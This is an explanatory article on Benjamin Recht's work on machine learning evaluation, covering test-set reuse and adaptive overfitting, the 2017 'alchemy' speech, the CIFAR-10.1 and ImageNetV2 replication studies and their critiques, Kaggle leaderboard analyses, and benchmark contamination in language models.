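# Benjamin Recht on machine learning evaluation and AI hype

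## Test sets, overfitting and the 2017 "alchemy" speech

Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He became known for his work in optimization, statistics and randomized algorithms, and is now at least as well known for asking what evaluations of machine learning can show. Much of his writing on evaluation appears on his blog, arg min, which began on his own website and later moved to Substack. The interviewer in Reboot's *Probability at the End of the Information Age*, one of his doctoral students, introduced him as "that one prof who blogs about math".

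Most machine learning papers justify a new technique by its improved score on a few standard tests, usually without a theory of why it should work. If the scores are misleading, there is little other evidence that the technique works.

### Training sets, test sets and benchmarks

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behavior from examples instead of hand-written rules. It is hard to evaluate because it can do perfectly on examples it has stored and badly on everything else.

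Moritz Hardt and Recht describe an early use of a test set in their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers. Highleyman mailed the data on punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who built a recognizer from the characters of 40 writers, his training set, and scored it on those of the other ten, his test set. A test set consists of examples withheld from training and used only to score a model.

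One kind of recognizer compares each new character with every stored one and copies the label of the closest match. It makes no mistakes on its own training set, since each character's closest match is itself. When a team at the Stanford Research Institute tried this method on Highleyman's data, its error rate was 47.5%. A model overfits when it learns the quirks of particular examples along with the pattern they share. It then scores well on the data it was trained on but much worse on new data.

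Highleyman sent copies of the cards to other laboratories, which made their results comparable. Bledsoe got about 60% of the test characters wrong, Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation 41.7%, and the Stanford Research Institute team, with a better method, 31.7%. Hardt and Recht count this as the first benchmark in machine learning, meaning a shared dataset and scoring rule used to rank competing models.

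### A decade on the same pictures

Two much larger image benchmarks dominated the 2010s. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) gives its standard split as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. "ImageNet" usually means the 2012 edition of an annual competition, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, 118 of them breeds of dog. The organizers kept the official test labels hidden, so researchers mostly use another 50,000 labeled images as the test set.

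ImageNet's prestige dates from that 2012 contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that beat the previous best by about nine percentage points, and nearly all of computer vision switched to the same type of network. Ludwig Schmidt says in the lecture *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that Krizhevsky had spent a year tuning the network on ImageNet.

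Schmidt, a co-author of Recht's, also contrasts ideal practice with typical practice. Ideally, a researcher collects data, tunes the model on a separate validation set, and computes the test score once at the end. Typically, the researcher downloads a dataset with a fixed public split and somebody else's model, then tunes the model without a validation set. By 2017 people had been working this way on CIFAR-10 for almost ten years, with the same 10,000 test images.

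Textbooks had long warned against reusing test data to improve a model. In 1973 Richard Duda and Peter Hart described repeatedly refining a classifier based on its results on the same test data. They called this "training on the testing data" and observed that it often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new samples. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman advised keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. Schmidt's slides quote a 2019 blog post by Luke Oakden-Rayner asking whether the record-breaking of the mid-2010s was anything other than "crowdsourced overfitting".

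### What the mathematics guarantees

In the ideal case, one model, chosen beforehand, is tested on n examples drawn independently from the population of interest. Its error rate on those examples will differ a little, by chance, from its true error rate on the whole population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a difference larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).

With k models there are k chances to be unlucky. The union bound is the crude but safe observation that the probability of at least one mishap is no more than the separate probabilities added together. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, combine the two:

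P(at least one of the k estimates is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to run, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k estimates then lies within

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the truth. For a test set the size of CIFAR-10's, n = 10,000, and a 5% risk, δ = 0.05, a single model gives √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A million models give √(ln 40,000,000 / 20,000), about 3.0 points. Scoring a million times as many models barely doubles the margin, because k enters only through its logarithm. On this arithmetic a test set is very hard to wear out.

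Even so, 3 points is a lot when models have similar scores. The five best CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues examined in 2018 had published accuracies between 96.9% and 97.1%. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the uncertainty for models that accurate. The usual 95% interval for any one of them is about 0.3 points either way, but that is still wider than the whole spread among the five.

### Where the guarantee fails

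Everything above assumes that the models were fixed before anyone looked at a score. A textbook from 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*, puts the difficulty in terms of a researcher who has done everything properly, scores one model, and then has an idea for a second. The second model comes after a look at the first one's result, so the test set is no longer a fresh sample with respect to it. "You do not have a test set!" is the book's verdict. (Recht later argued that machine learning needs much less of this statistical apparatus than textbooks suppose.)

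Blum and Hardt give a procedure that shows how much damage the dependence can do. Take a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant who knows nothing at all about the subject:

1. The contestant submits 1,000 lists of coin-flip answers. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, though luck typically moves the scores about half a point up or down.
2. The contestant keeps the lists that scored above 50%, roughly 500 of them. On average a kept list agrees with 50.4% of the test answers.
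3. For each question, the contestant takes the majority answer among the kept lists.

A lean of 0.4 points is nothing in one list. Over 500 independent votes it adds up, and the majority is right on about 57% of the test questions. On new questions it is right half the time, since it is still made of coin flips. In general the procedure inflates the score by an amount of order √(k/n), which grows far faster than the logarithmic margin for models fixed in advance. With 10,000 test questions the comparison looks like this:

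| Random classifiers scored (k) | 95% margin for k models fixed in advance | Inflation of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | about 2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | about 7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | about 21 points |

The guarantee holds for the coin-flip lists but fails for the final vote, because only the vote depends on earlier scores. This is adaptive overfitting, in which test scores are inflated because someone chose or tuned models in response to earlier scores on the same test set. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 of them to score a public leaderboard. The public score kept improving while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

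Hardt and Recht show by counting that it can't get much worse than this. A score on n examples can take only n + 1 values, so someone who reacts to k successive scores can arrive at no more than about (n + 1)^k different models. Applying the union bound to all of them changes the ln k in the formula to roughly k·ln n. For 1,000 rounds on 10,000 examples, the resulting margin is 68 percentage points, which is effectively no guarantee.

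Researchers don't build image classifiers out of coin flips, but they routinely follow a similar procedure: they try many variants, keep the ones that score well and combine them. The theory can't establish how close this practice comes to the worst case, and there were reasons to think it stays well short. Blum and Hardt examined a real contest on the competition site Kaggle, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, and found little overfitting. They suggested that little information about the test set leaks out if people consult it only to see whether they have clearly beaten the previous best.

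The number of classes also affects how easily a test set can be overfit. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that, in the worst case, the number of test scores needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They then deliberately tried to overfit the ImageNet test set, starting from a good model's predictions and concentrating on the labels it ranked highest. Their best attempt gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores. This is reassuring about accidental overfitting, though 3 points would still be enough to reorder a leaderboard. The result came nearly a year and a half after the argument over rigor that Recht had helped to start.

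### The speech

In December 2017 Recht and Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received the Test of Time award at NIPS (now called NeurIPS), the field's leading conference. The award honors a paper that has held up for a decade. Their paper, "Random Features for Large-scale Kernel Machines", showed how to approximate computationally demanding kernel methods with a faster randomized method. They wrote the acceptance speech together, and Rahimi delivered it. It included the widely repeated line "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

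Recht had already been complaining about benchmarks. At Columbia that September, he called CIFAR-10 a dumb dataset and said people read far too much into performance on it, according to Kiran Vodrahalli's notes in *What can Deep Learning learn from Liner Regression?* (2017).

Rahimi and Recht explained themselves a few days after the speech in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), on the arg min blog. By alchemy they meant a way of working that produces practical results without an understanding of why. They did not intend it as an insult. One example was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. It works amazingly well, they wrote, and "we don't understand" it. (Rahimi had meant to include the praise on stage and forgot it in a moment of panic.)

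The speech also criticized gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network by many small corrections. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or one of its variants can fit it. A faster optimizer may then do worse on the test set simply because they chose the network to suit the slower one. The speech also gave examples of fragility. In one, a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero, but Recht and Rahimi conceded that this was a plain software bug. They stood by two others, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a drastically different solution.

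Rahimi and Recht called for rigor, which many listeners took to mean theorems. In the addendum, they insisted that they meant better experiments. They complained that empiricism had become synonymous with "beating benchmarks" and asked for controlled experiments, like those in physics, that isolate one effect at a time. The following year, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues made this more concrete by proposing that researchers delete the parts of an algorithm one by one to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results.

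In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has usually come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. Theorists, he said, rarely take up a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because the field had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. The networks had no guarantee of convergence, and researchers preferred methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

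LeCun's historical argument is a serious one, and the success of neural networks since 2012 supports it. A post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, conceded this but added that someone who wants to understand the terrain may sensibly begin where the light is good. But LeCun was mostly answering a demand for theory, and Rahimi and Recht had asked for experiments. His examples are also easier to check than a neural network. Anyone can see whether a steam engine pumps the water out of a mine, even without knowing thermodynamics. In 2017, the evidence that an image classifier worked was largely its score on a test set that the whole field had been reusing for years.

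So LeCun's defense depended on the benchmarks being sound, and the critics had not shown that they were unsound. Six months later, Recht and colleagues released a paper describing a new CIFAR-10 test set they had built. The paper opened with the question "How reliable are our current measures of progress in machine learning?" At the time of the speech, nobody knew whether the rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy came from years of real improvement or from gradual overfitting to the 10,000 test images, and the published scores would have looked the same either way.

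## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2018 to 2020

To distinguish between the two explanations, Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built a new test set for CIFAR-10 in 2018 and another for ImageNet in 2019. Overfitted models should score worse on images that nobody had tuned against, and the newest models' scores should drop the most. A footnote to the 2019 paper describes Recht's contribution: "Authors ordered alphabetically. Ben did none of the work."

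### CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10 suited the experiment because its makers had left many images unused in their source, Tiny Images. Other researchers had gathered that collection of 80 million small pictures by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues went back to the collection and looked up the exact duplicate of every CIFAR-10 image to learn the keyword used to find it. The 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in all, covered more than 95% of the dataset. The most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of airliners would not have matched the original.

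One author then took the role of the students who had labeled the original dataset, selecting about 9,000 candidate images. A second author took the role of the supervising researchers and discarded any unclear images. From the rest, they sampled about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no model on the new test set, called CIFAR-10.1, until it was final.

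Every model did worse on the new CIFAR-10 test set. The 2018 paper covered 30 models and reported that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for deep networks. Two standard designs, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93% to about 85%. The 2019 results covered 34 models, with drops of 3 to 15 points. A new best model had the smallest drop, from 98.4% to 95.5%. The largest, from 83.3% to 67.9%, was for a shallow model built on random features, the family of methods for which Rahimi and Recht had won their award.

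The team tried several mundane explanations, and none went far:

- Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images raised its score from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- About 8% of the original test images had near-duplicates elsewhere in CIFAR-10, which makes them easy. Leaving them out would lower a 93% score to about 92.4%.
- A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, hardly better than guessing.
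- Nine graduate students labeled the images that models found hardest in each set. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones, though with only 115 new images this was a small check.

### ImageNetV2

The new ImageNet test set took more work to build. ImageNet's 50,000 public test images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team searched Flickr too, mostly for photographs from the year after the original collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have used a model trained on ImageNet and so favored pictures that such models already recognize. The search produced 208,145 candidates, many of them useless.

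The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter the candidates, as ImageNet's makers had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the definition of one class and ticked the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team also included original ImageNet images in the grids to measure how often the same workers selected them.

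They then assembled three test sets of 10,000 images each, ten per class, from the same candidates. For MatchedFrequency, they sorted the original images of each class into five bins by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that bin. For Threshold0.7, they drew images with a frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images with the highest frequencies in each class. They checked every image by hand and replaced the bad ones, including some great white shark pictures that showed museum models.

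| Test set | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy | Best model | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | | 82.9% | 56.5% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | 80.2% | 51.3% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | 83.9% | 58.2% |

The accuracies here are "top-1", meaning the model's first guess has to match the label. AlexNet is the Krizhevsky network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

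MatchedFrequency imitated the original most closely, and it is the version people usually mean by ImageNetV2. The best model's "top-5" score, which allows five guesses, fell from 96% to 90% on it. Winners of the annual contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the loss amounted to roughly five years of progress. But the choice among three reasonable ways of picking correctly labeled photographs, a step that papers usually describe in a sentence or two, moved the average score by about 14 points.

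### Three gaps

Call the original test set S and the population it came from D, and call the new test set and its population S′ and D′. With A for accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(D), is the amount by which tuning on the old test images has inflated the old score. The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or scored on and the data it is later used on. Here, the new images may be harder. The generalization gap, A(D′) − A(S′), comes from random variation in sampling the new images.

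Chance can't explain the drop of nearly twelve points, because with 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends at most about one point either way. The other two gaps can't be measured separately, because nobody can observe A(D) or A(D′). A single model's twelve-point drop could therefore come from overfitting, harder images, or both.

### Why many models say more than one

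The two gaps would produce different patterns across dozens of models from different years. Later models were developed after more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If adaptive overfitting were behind the progress, part of each gain on the old test set would disappear on the new one, and a plot of new scores against old ones would flatten out.

On the original CIFAR-10 test set, ResNet-110, a design from 2016, scored 93.5%, and a 2017 network called Shake-Shake, with an addition called Cutout, scored 97.1%. On CIFAR-10.1 they scored 85.2% and 93.0%, so the newer network's lead grew from 3.6 points to 7.8. The lead should have shrunk if it had come from fitting the old test images.

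The other models followed the same pattern closely enough for a straight line to describe them:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. The rankings barely changed, with no CIFAR-10 model moving more than four places out of 34 and no ImageNet model more than five out of 67.

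A slope above one is less impressive than it looks, though. Scores bunch up near 100%, so a harder test costs a 97% model fewer points than a 93% model even when it affects both equally. Schmidt and his co-authors sketch a simple model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties themselves follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is

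accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to every score undoes the bunching. Old and new scores then lie on a straight line, and if the new images are harder but no more varied, every classifier drops by the same amount. Recht and his coauthors offer this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation. It fits the pair above rather well: on the transformed scale, ResNet-110 drops by 0.47 and the Shake-Shake network by 0.42. So the newer network was not much more robust than the older one, though overfitting should have made its drop the larger of the two.

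These results could not rule out one kind of overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated all scores by about the same amount, the line would shift down without flattening. Detecting that would have required a second test set, set aside when the data were first collected and kept hidden for years, and the team knew of no such set for either benchmark. Still, uniform inflation would not have misled researchers about which models were better, and it would have done far less damage than the worst-case bound on test-set reuse allowed.

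### The trouble with ten annotators

The weak point of ImageNetV2 was the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of a very large crowd of workers who would select it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that matching on such estimates lets in harder images, even when the errors in the votes average out to zero.

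A made-up example shows how. Suppose every image is either clear, in which case 90% of workers would select it, or murky, in which case 50% would. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so suppose also that 90% of the original test set is clear, compared with only 20% of the raw Flickr pool. The matching then uses images that got exactly eight votes out of ten. A clear image gets eight votes about 19% of the time, and a murky one about 4%.

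| Images with 8 votes out of 10 | Share that are clear | Average true selection frequency |
|---|---|---|
| From the original test set | 98% | 89% |
| From the Flickr pool | 52% | 71% |

Both groups of images measure 80%, but the Flickr images are much harder. The pool contains so many unclear images that those that got eight of ten votes by chance make up nearly half of the matched set. This is regression to the mean, in which a noisy measurement tends to overstate a case from a poor group and understate one from a good group. Rechecking the same ten votes would not expose the difference, because every matched image has eight of them, so new people have to be asked.

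Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% of the votes and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, compared with 71% and 73% in the first study. Both figures rose, probably because the new study screened its workers, but the original images now scored higher than the ImageNetV2 images. The bias also appears in the first study's own data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the ten votes and used the rest as a check, the chosen images averaged 71% on the votes used to choose them and 69% on the others. This finding is awkward for a project about test-set reuse, because the ImageNetV2 team had made a similar mistake by judging the images by the same votes it used to choose them.

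To measure this effect, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to match the original selection frequencies and estimated what the models would then have scored. Using the 40 votes without correction reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes are still noisy, they also tried two corrections. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, reduced the estimated drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may also be bias, since they did not model the difference between strict and lenient workers.

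About 8 points of the 11.7-point drop came from a test set that was harder than its creators believed. This makes the "five years of progress" comparison much weaker. Schmidt and his co-authors had already attributed the drop to slightly harder images, but they wrongly thought they had matched the difficulty as far as votes could measure it.

The correction also lowers the ImageNet slope from 1.13 in Engstrom and colleagues' own fit to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, so a point gained on the old images no longer clearly brings more than a point on the new ones. This is arguably a better test of overfitting than the original, because real progress should produce a slope of about one when both test sets are equally hard, as it did here. Even if the slope were 0.92, the bottom of the range, only about 2 of the 26 points between AlexNet and the best model would be illusory. The remaining 3.6-point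 drop in accuracy could still include an equal boost on the old images for every model. The criticism doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, because nobody had matched its images on votes.

### People on the same images

The selection frequencies came from workers who, in the first study, earned ten cents per grid of 48 images. An image that many workers skipped might be hard for anyone, or only for someone in a hurry. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, including Recht and Schmidt, compared models with people who had trained for the task in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020).

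They first had to fix the scoring, because ImageNet allows only one label per image. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes. Three of the authors marked as right or wrong 182,597 predictions by 72 models on 40,683 images, about half of them from the original test set and half from the three versions of ImageNetV2. They found that 18% of the original images had more than one correct label. Under the resulting "multi-label" score, any correct label counts.

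Five authors then trained on other ImageNet images. They practiced on terriers, monkeys and stingrays, consulted a dog-show judge, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling the classes apart. Each of them labeled 1,000 original and 1,000 new images in shuffled order, and could refer to the guide and 100 example pictures per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per image.

| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
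|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Labeler A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Labeler B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Labeler C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Labeler D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Labeler E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people scored within a point of their original result on the new images, while all 72 models dropped by 5 to 8 points. The models had dropped by 11 to 14 points under the old scoring, so strict labels had caused part of that drop. FixRes, a model, and Labeler D, a person, started out almost level, but FixRes lost 5.9 points and Labeler D lost 0.9, so the people's steadiness can't be explained by near-perfect scores having little room to fall.

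The five labelers were a small sample, and a motivated one because they were also authors. Three of them had seen the test images months earlier, while reviewing the labels. Labelers D and E had not, and their accuracy held up just as well. The labelers struggled most with animals, and the ten images that all five got wrong showed nine dogs and a monkey. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best labeler scored above 99% on both test sets, while the best model scored 95% and 89%.

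This limits how far the bias in ImageNetV2 can excuse the models' drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues explain most of the drop in the sense that they identify the images responsible, which casual workers select less often. Shankar and colleagues found that trained people label the new images about as well as the old ones, which no model they tested in 2020 could do.

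## What evaluation can show, from Kaggle to language models

The new test sets covered only two benchmarks, both made up of photographs and dominated by one type of neural network. They also couldn't fully separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of harder images. In 2019 Recht and several Berkeley colleagues published two more studies, one that looked for overfitting in a much wider range of tasks and another that tried to explain why there had been so little of it.

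### 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle had been running a cleaner version of the experiment for years. The site splits each contest's test set, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. They see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. A random split should make the two parts about equally hard, so a public score well above the private one points to adaptive overfitting.

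Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Among the contests scored on plain accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, and its public test set had 249,344 examples. With that many submissions, Blum and Hardt's coin-flip attack would raise the public score on a yes-or-no test of the same size by about 8 percentage points. In the contest itself, public and private accuracy stayed almost equal.

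The same was true of nearly all 34 contests scored on accuracy. The one clear exception was a robotics contest whose organizers confirmed that the split had not been properly random. Four others had sizable average gaps, and all four had very little test data. One had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and her co-authors tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

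They also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, these submissions did about one percentage point worse on the private data, with accuracies around 55%. In a speech recognition contest, the top submissions did about one point better on the private data.

The team also ran a stricter check, calculating for each submission how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Many gaps were too large to be luck, especially among the top submissions. But with about 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and most of these gaps were under one point.

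So some overfitting probably occurred, but it had little effect. That may not hold outside Kaggle, where contestants have a reason not to chase the public score because they know a hidden one will decide the prize. Researchers working on ImageNet had no such deterrent. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches that try many settings and keep whichever does best on validation data. About 60% of the searches showed no sign of over-tuning, and the rest showed at least some.

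### Models that are wrong together

Mania, Miller and colleagues pointed out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that the union bound is too pessimistic when models resemble each other, because it counts each model as a separate risk. If two models get exactly the same images right and wrong, luck in the choice of test images affects both equally, so testing the second adds no risk.

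They measured how often two models agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong about an image. If models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, they would agree with probability

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

For 66 ImageNet models, this formula gives an average of 62% over all pairs, but the actual average was 85%. More than a quarter of the images were classified correctly by all 66 models, and 4.7% were misclassified by all of them.

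The next step was to ask how many models one could score on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still trust every result to within one point, with 95% confidence. The answer depends on what one assumes about the overlap:

| Assumption | Number of models |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary union bound) | 257,397 |
| Every pair agrees on at least 85% of images | about 1 million |
| Some images are easy for all models, and mistakes on the rest are independent | about 100 million |

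The last row shows the mechanism best. To match the measured agreement and an average accuracy of 75.6%, about 65% of images would have to be easy for every model, with each model getting 69% of the rest wrong. A test set may contain slightly too many hard images, but this affects all the models together and so counts only once. Only the chance variation in how many of the hard images a model gets wrong counts separately for each model, and it accounts for less than half the variance.

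The 100 million figure is an idealization, since real models don't make independent mistakes on hard images. All three figures also assume that nobody chose a model after seeing another model's score. Mania and colleagues prove a version for adaptive choices, but it requires the models a researcher might end up with to fall into relatively few groups of similar models, which is hard to verify for human researchers. They did check similarity for one automated search that picks network designs by their scores. Its 20 best designs for CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.6% of images, compared with the 94% expected if models of the same accuracy made independent mistakes. This extra similarity raised the number of safely testable models twelvefold. They regard similarity as part of the explanation, along with the large number of classes and how researchers use leaderboards.

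### Open code or error bars

Years of reuse had not ruined the benchmarks, despite textbook warnings. To explain the field's progress, Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, follows the statistician David Donoho, who in 2024 credited advances in AI to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share data and code, can re-run each other's results at once, and compete on common tasks. Recht adds that openness brought faster code, new applications and outside scrutiny. He even suggests that one might blame the "AI winters", when interest in the field collapsed, on people ceasing to share benchmarks, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

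Recht also thinks that significance tests and error bars contributed very little. He defended this view in July 2025 in an exchange with Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who had called for more statistics in machine learning. He objected specifically to statistics that uses the law of large numbers and the union bound to make claims about new data, which he said had repeatedly produced bad advice for the field. He argued that it focuses on sampling error when systematic errors matter more, that making it compulsory would slow everyone down, and that anyone who doubts a result can run the code.

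Hullman objected that authors still need to match their claims to their evidence, and that critics who reject measures such as NeurIPS's long checklist for authors, and propose nothing else, seem to be saying that things are fine as they are. Recht replied that he was proposing something else, and that his one demand was for stronger norms of openness in code, data and models. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, found this a reasonable engineering view. He values preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before seeing the results, but wouldn't want to require even that.

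The ImageNetV2 episode supports both Recht's criticism of statistical tools and the case for using them. How the team chose its photographs mattered far more than sampling error, and error bars would not have revealed this. But Engstrom and colleagues later used statistics to find the flaw in the matching, which they could do because they had the original team's data. Recht's 2019 papers also use the tools he criticizes, p-values in one and a refined union bound in the other.

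Hullman's objection is harder to answer for language models, because readers usually can't run the code or see the training data. Recht is scathing about this. He considers releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) only a first step, like distributing a program without its source code. By October 2026 he knew of only two initiatives committed to releasing everything, Marin and AI2, and he considered both badly short of resources. His single requirement would rule out most of the models people use, and until companies meet it, someone still has to judge their claims about those models.

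### From datasets to exams

*Benchmarking Culture*, a March 2026 arg min post based on a conference talk, gives Recht's account of how machine learning evaluation reached its current form. He starts from a definition he has used since 2003, that machine learning is prediction from examples with as few other assumptions as possible. Nobody can formally prove that a method which worked on past examples will work on new ones, so researchers have to persuade each other through evaluation.

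Recht and Deb Raji, who taught a course with him in 2025, adapted a definition of evaluation from Peter Rossi, who studied social programs. They define evaluating a system as measuring how far its performance differs from what people said they expected of it. Recht thinks this definition leads to the problem machine learning is built to solve, which is doing well on average over a set of cases. People want evaluations to be fair and easy to inspect, so they use numbers. They want the result to cover many situations, so they average. Once they have announced the number that counts, everyone tries to improve it.

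In December, Recht (2026), in *Beyond the Forecast*, called this trap "metrical determinism". The choice of metric can change which forecast is best, even when the data are the same. Suppose a bus is on time four days out of five and 50 minutes late on the fifth. The best constant forecast of the delay is 10 minutes, the mean, if forecasters are penalized by the square of their error, but zero, the median, if they are penalized by the size of the error.

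The argument also explains why Recht doesn't equate good scores with understanding. Recht (2026) says in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* that understanding requires experiments, in which people intervene and rule out explanations. He and Rahimi asked for much the same in 2017.

In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht describes machine learning as a field that advances by demonstration. A successful paper shows that some method can predict Y from X. He thinks a paper claiming this can't be done is worthless, because some teenager will change the rules slightly and do it. Shared datasets made it possible to compare demonstrations, and contests added excitement. Success in a protein-folding contest even led to a Nobel Prize.

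Language models changed what people were demonstrating. OpenAI presented GPT-2 as a general-purpose predictor but tested it with fairly standard metrics. For GPT-3 it added tests of language inference that were harder to define. According to Recht, GPT-4 came with only a press release formatted like a paper, in which OpenAI boasted of the model's results on standardized exams. The public was impressed, which he counts as a success of a kind because impressing people is part of the purpose. But research products had become consumer products. The value of a coding agent now depends on programmers' experiences and "managers' fever dreams", he writes, and people will judge generative AI "with our wallets".

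### Do the old results carry over?

Exam scores are less trustworthy than ImageNet scores in one important respect, because language models train on vast amounts of text that may include the exam questions and answers. This problem is known as contamination. Image researchers reused their test images but trained on different ones. Similar models and large numbers of classes do not protect against contamination.

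In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI ran the equivalent of Recht's experiment on language models, using GSM1k, a new set of grade-school math problems they wrote to match a popular benchmark called GSM8K. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. In Recht's ImageNet experiment, the rankings had barely changed. The language models tested are now obsolete, but a leaderboard can still put models in the wrong order if some developers' scores are inflated and others' aren't.

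ImageNot, also from 2024, had a more encouraging result. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, and retrained well-known image networks on it from scratch. The networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence that competition on one dataset can lead to designs that work elsewhere. The evidence is weaker for commercial language models, because each company trains on its own undisclosed data, so rankings reflect the data as well as the designs.

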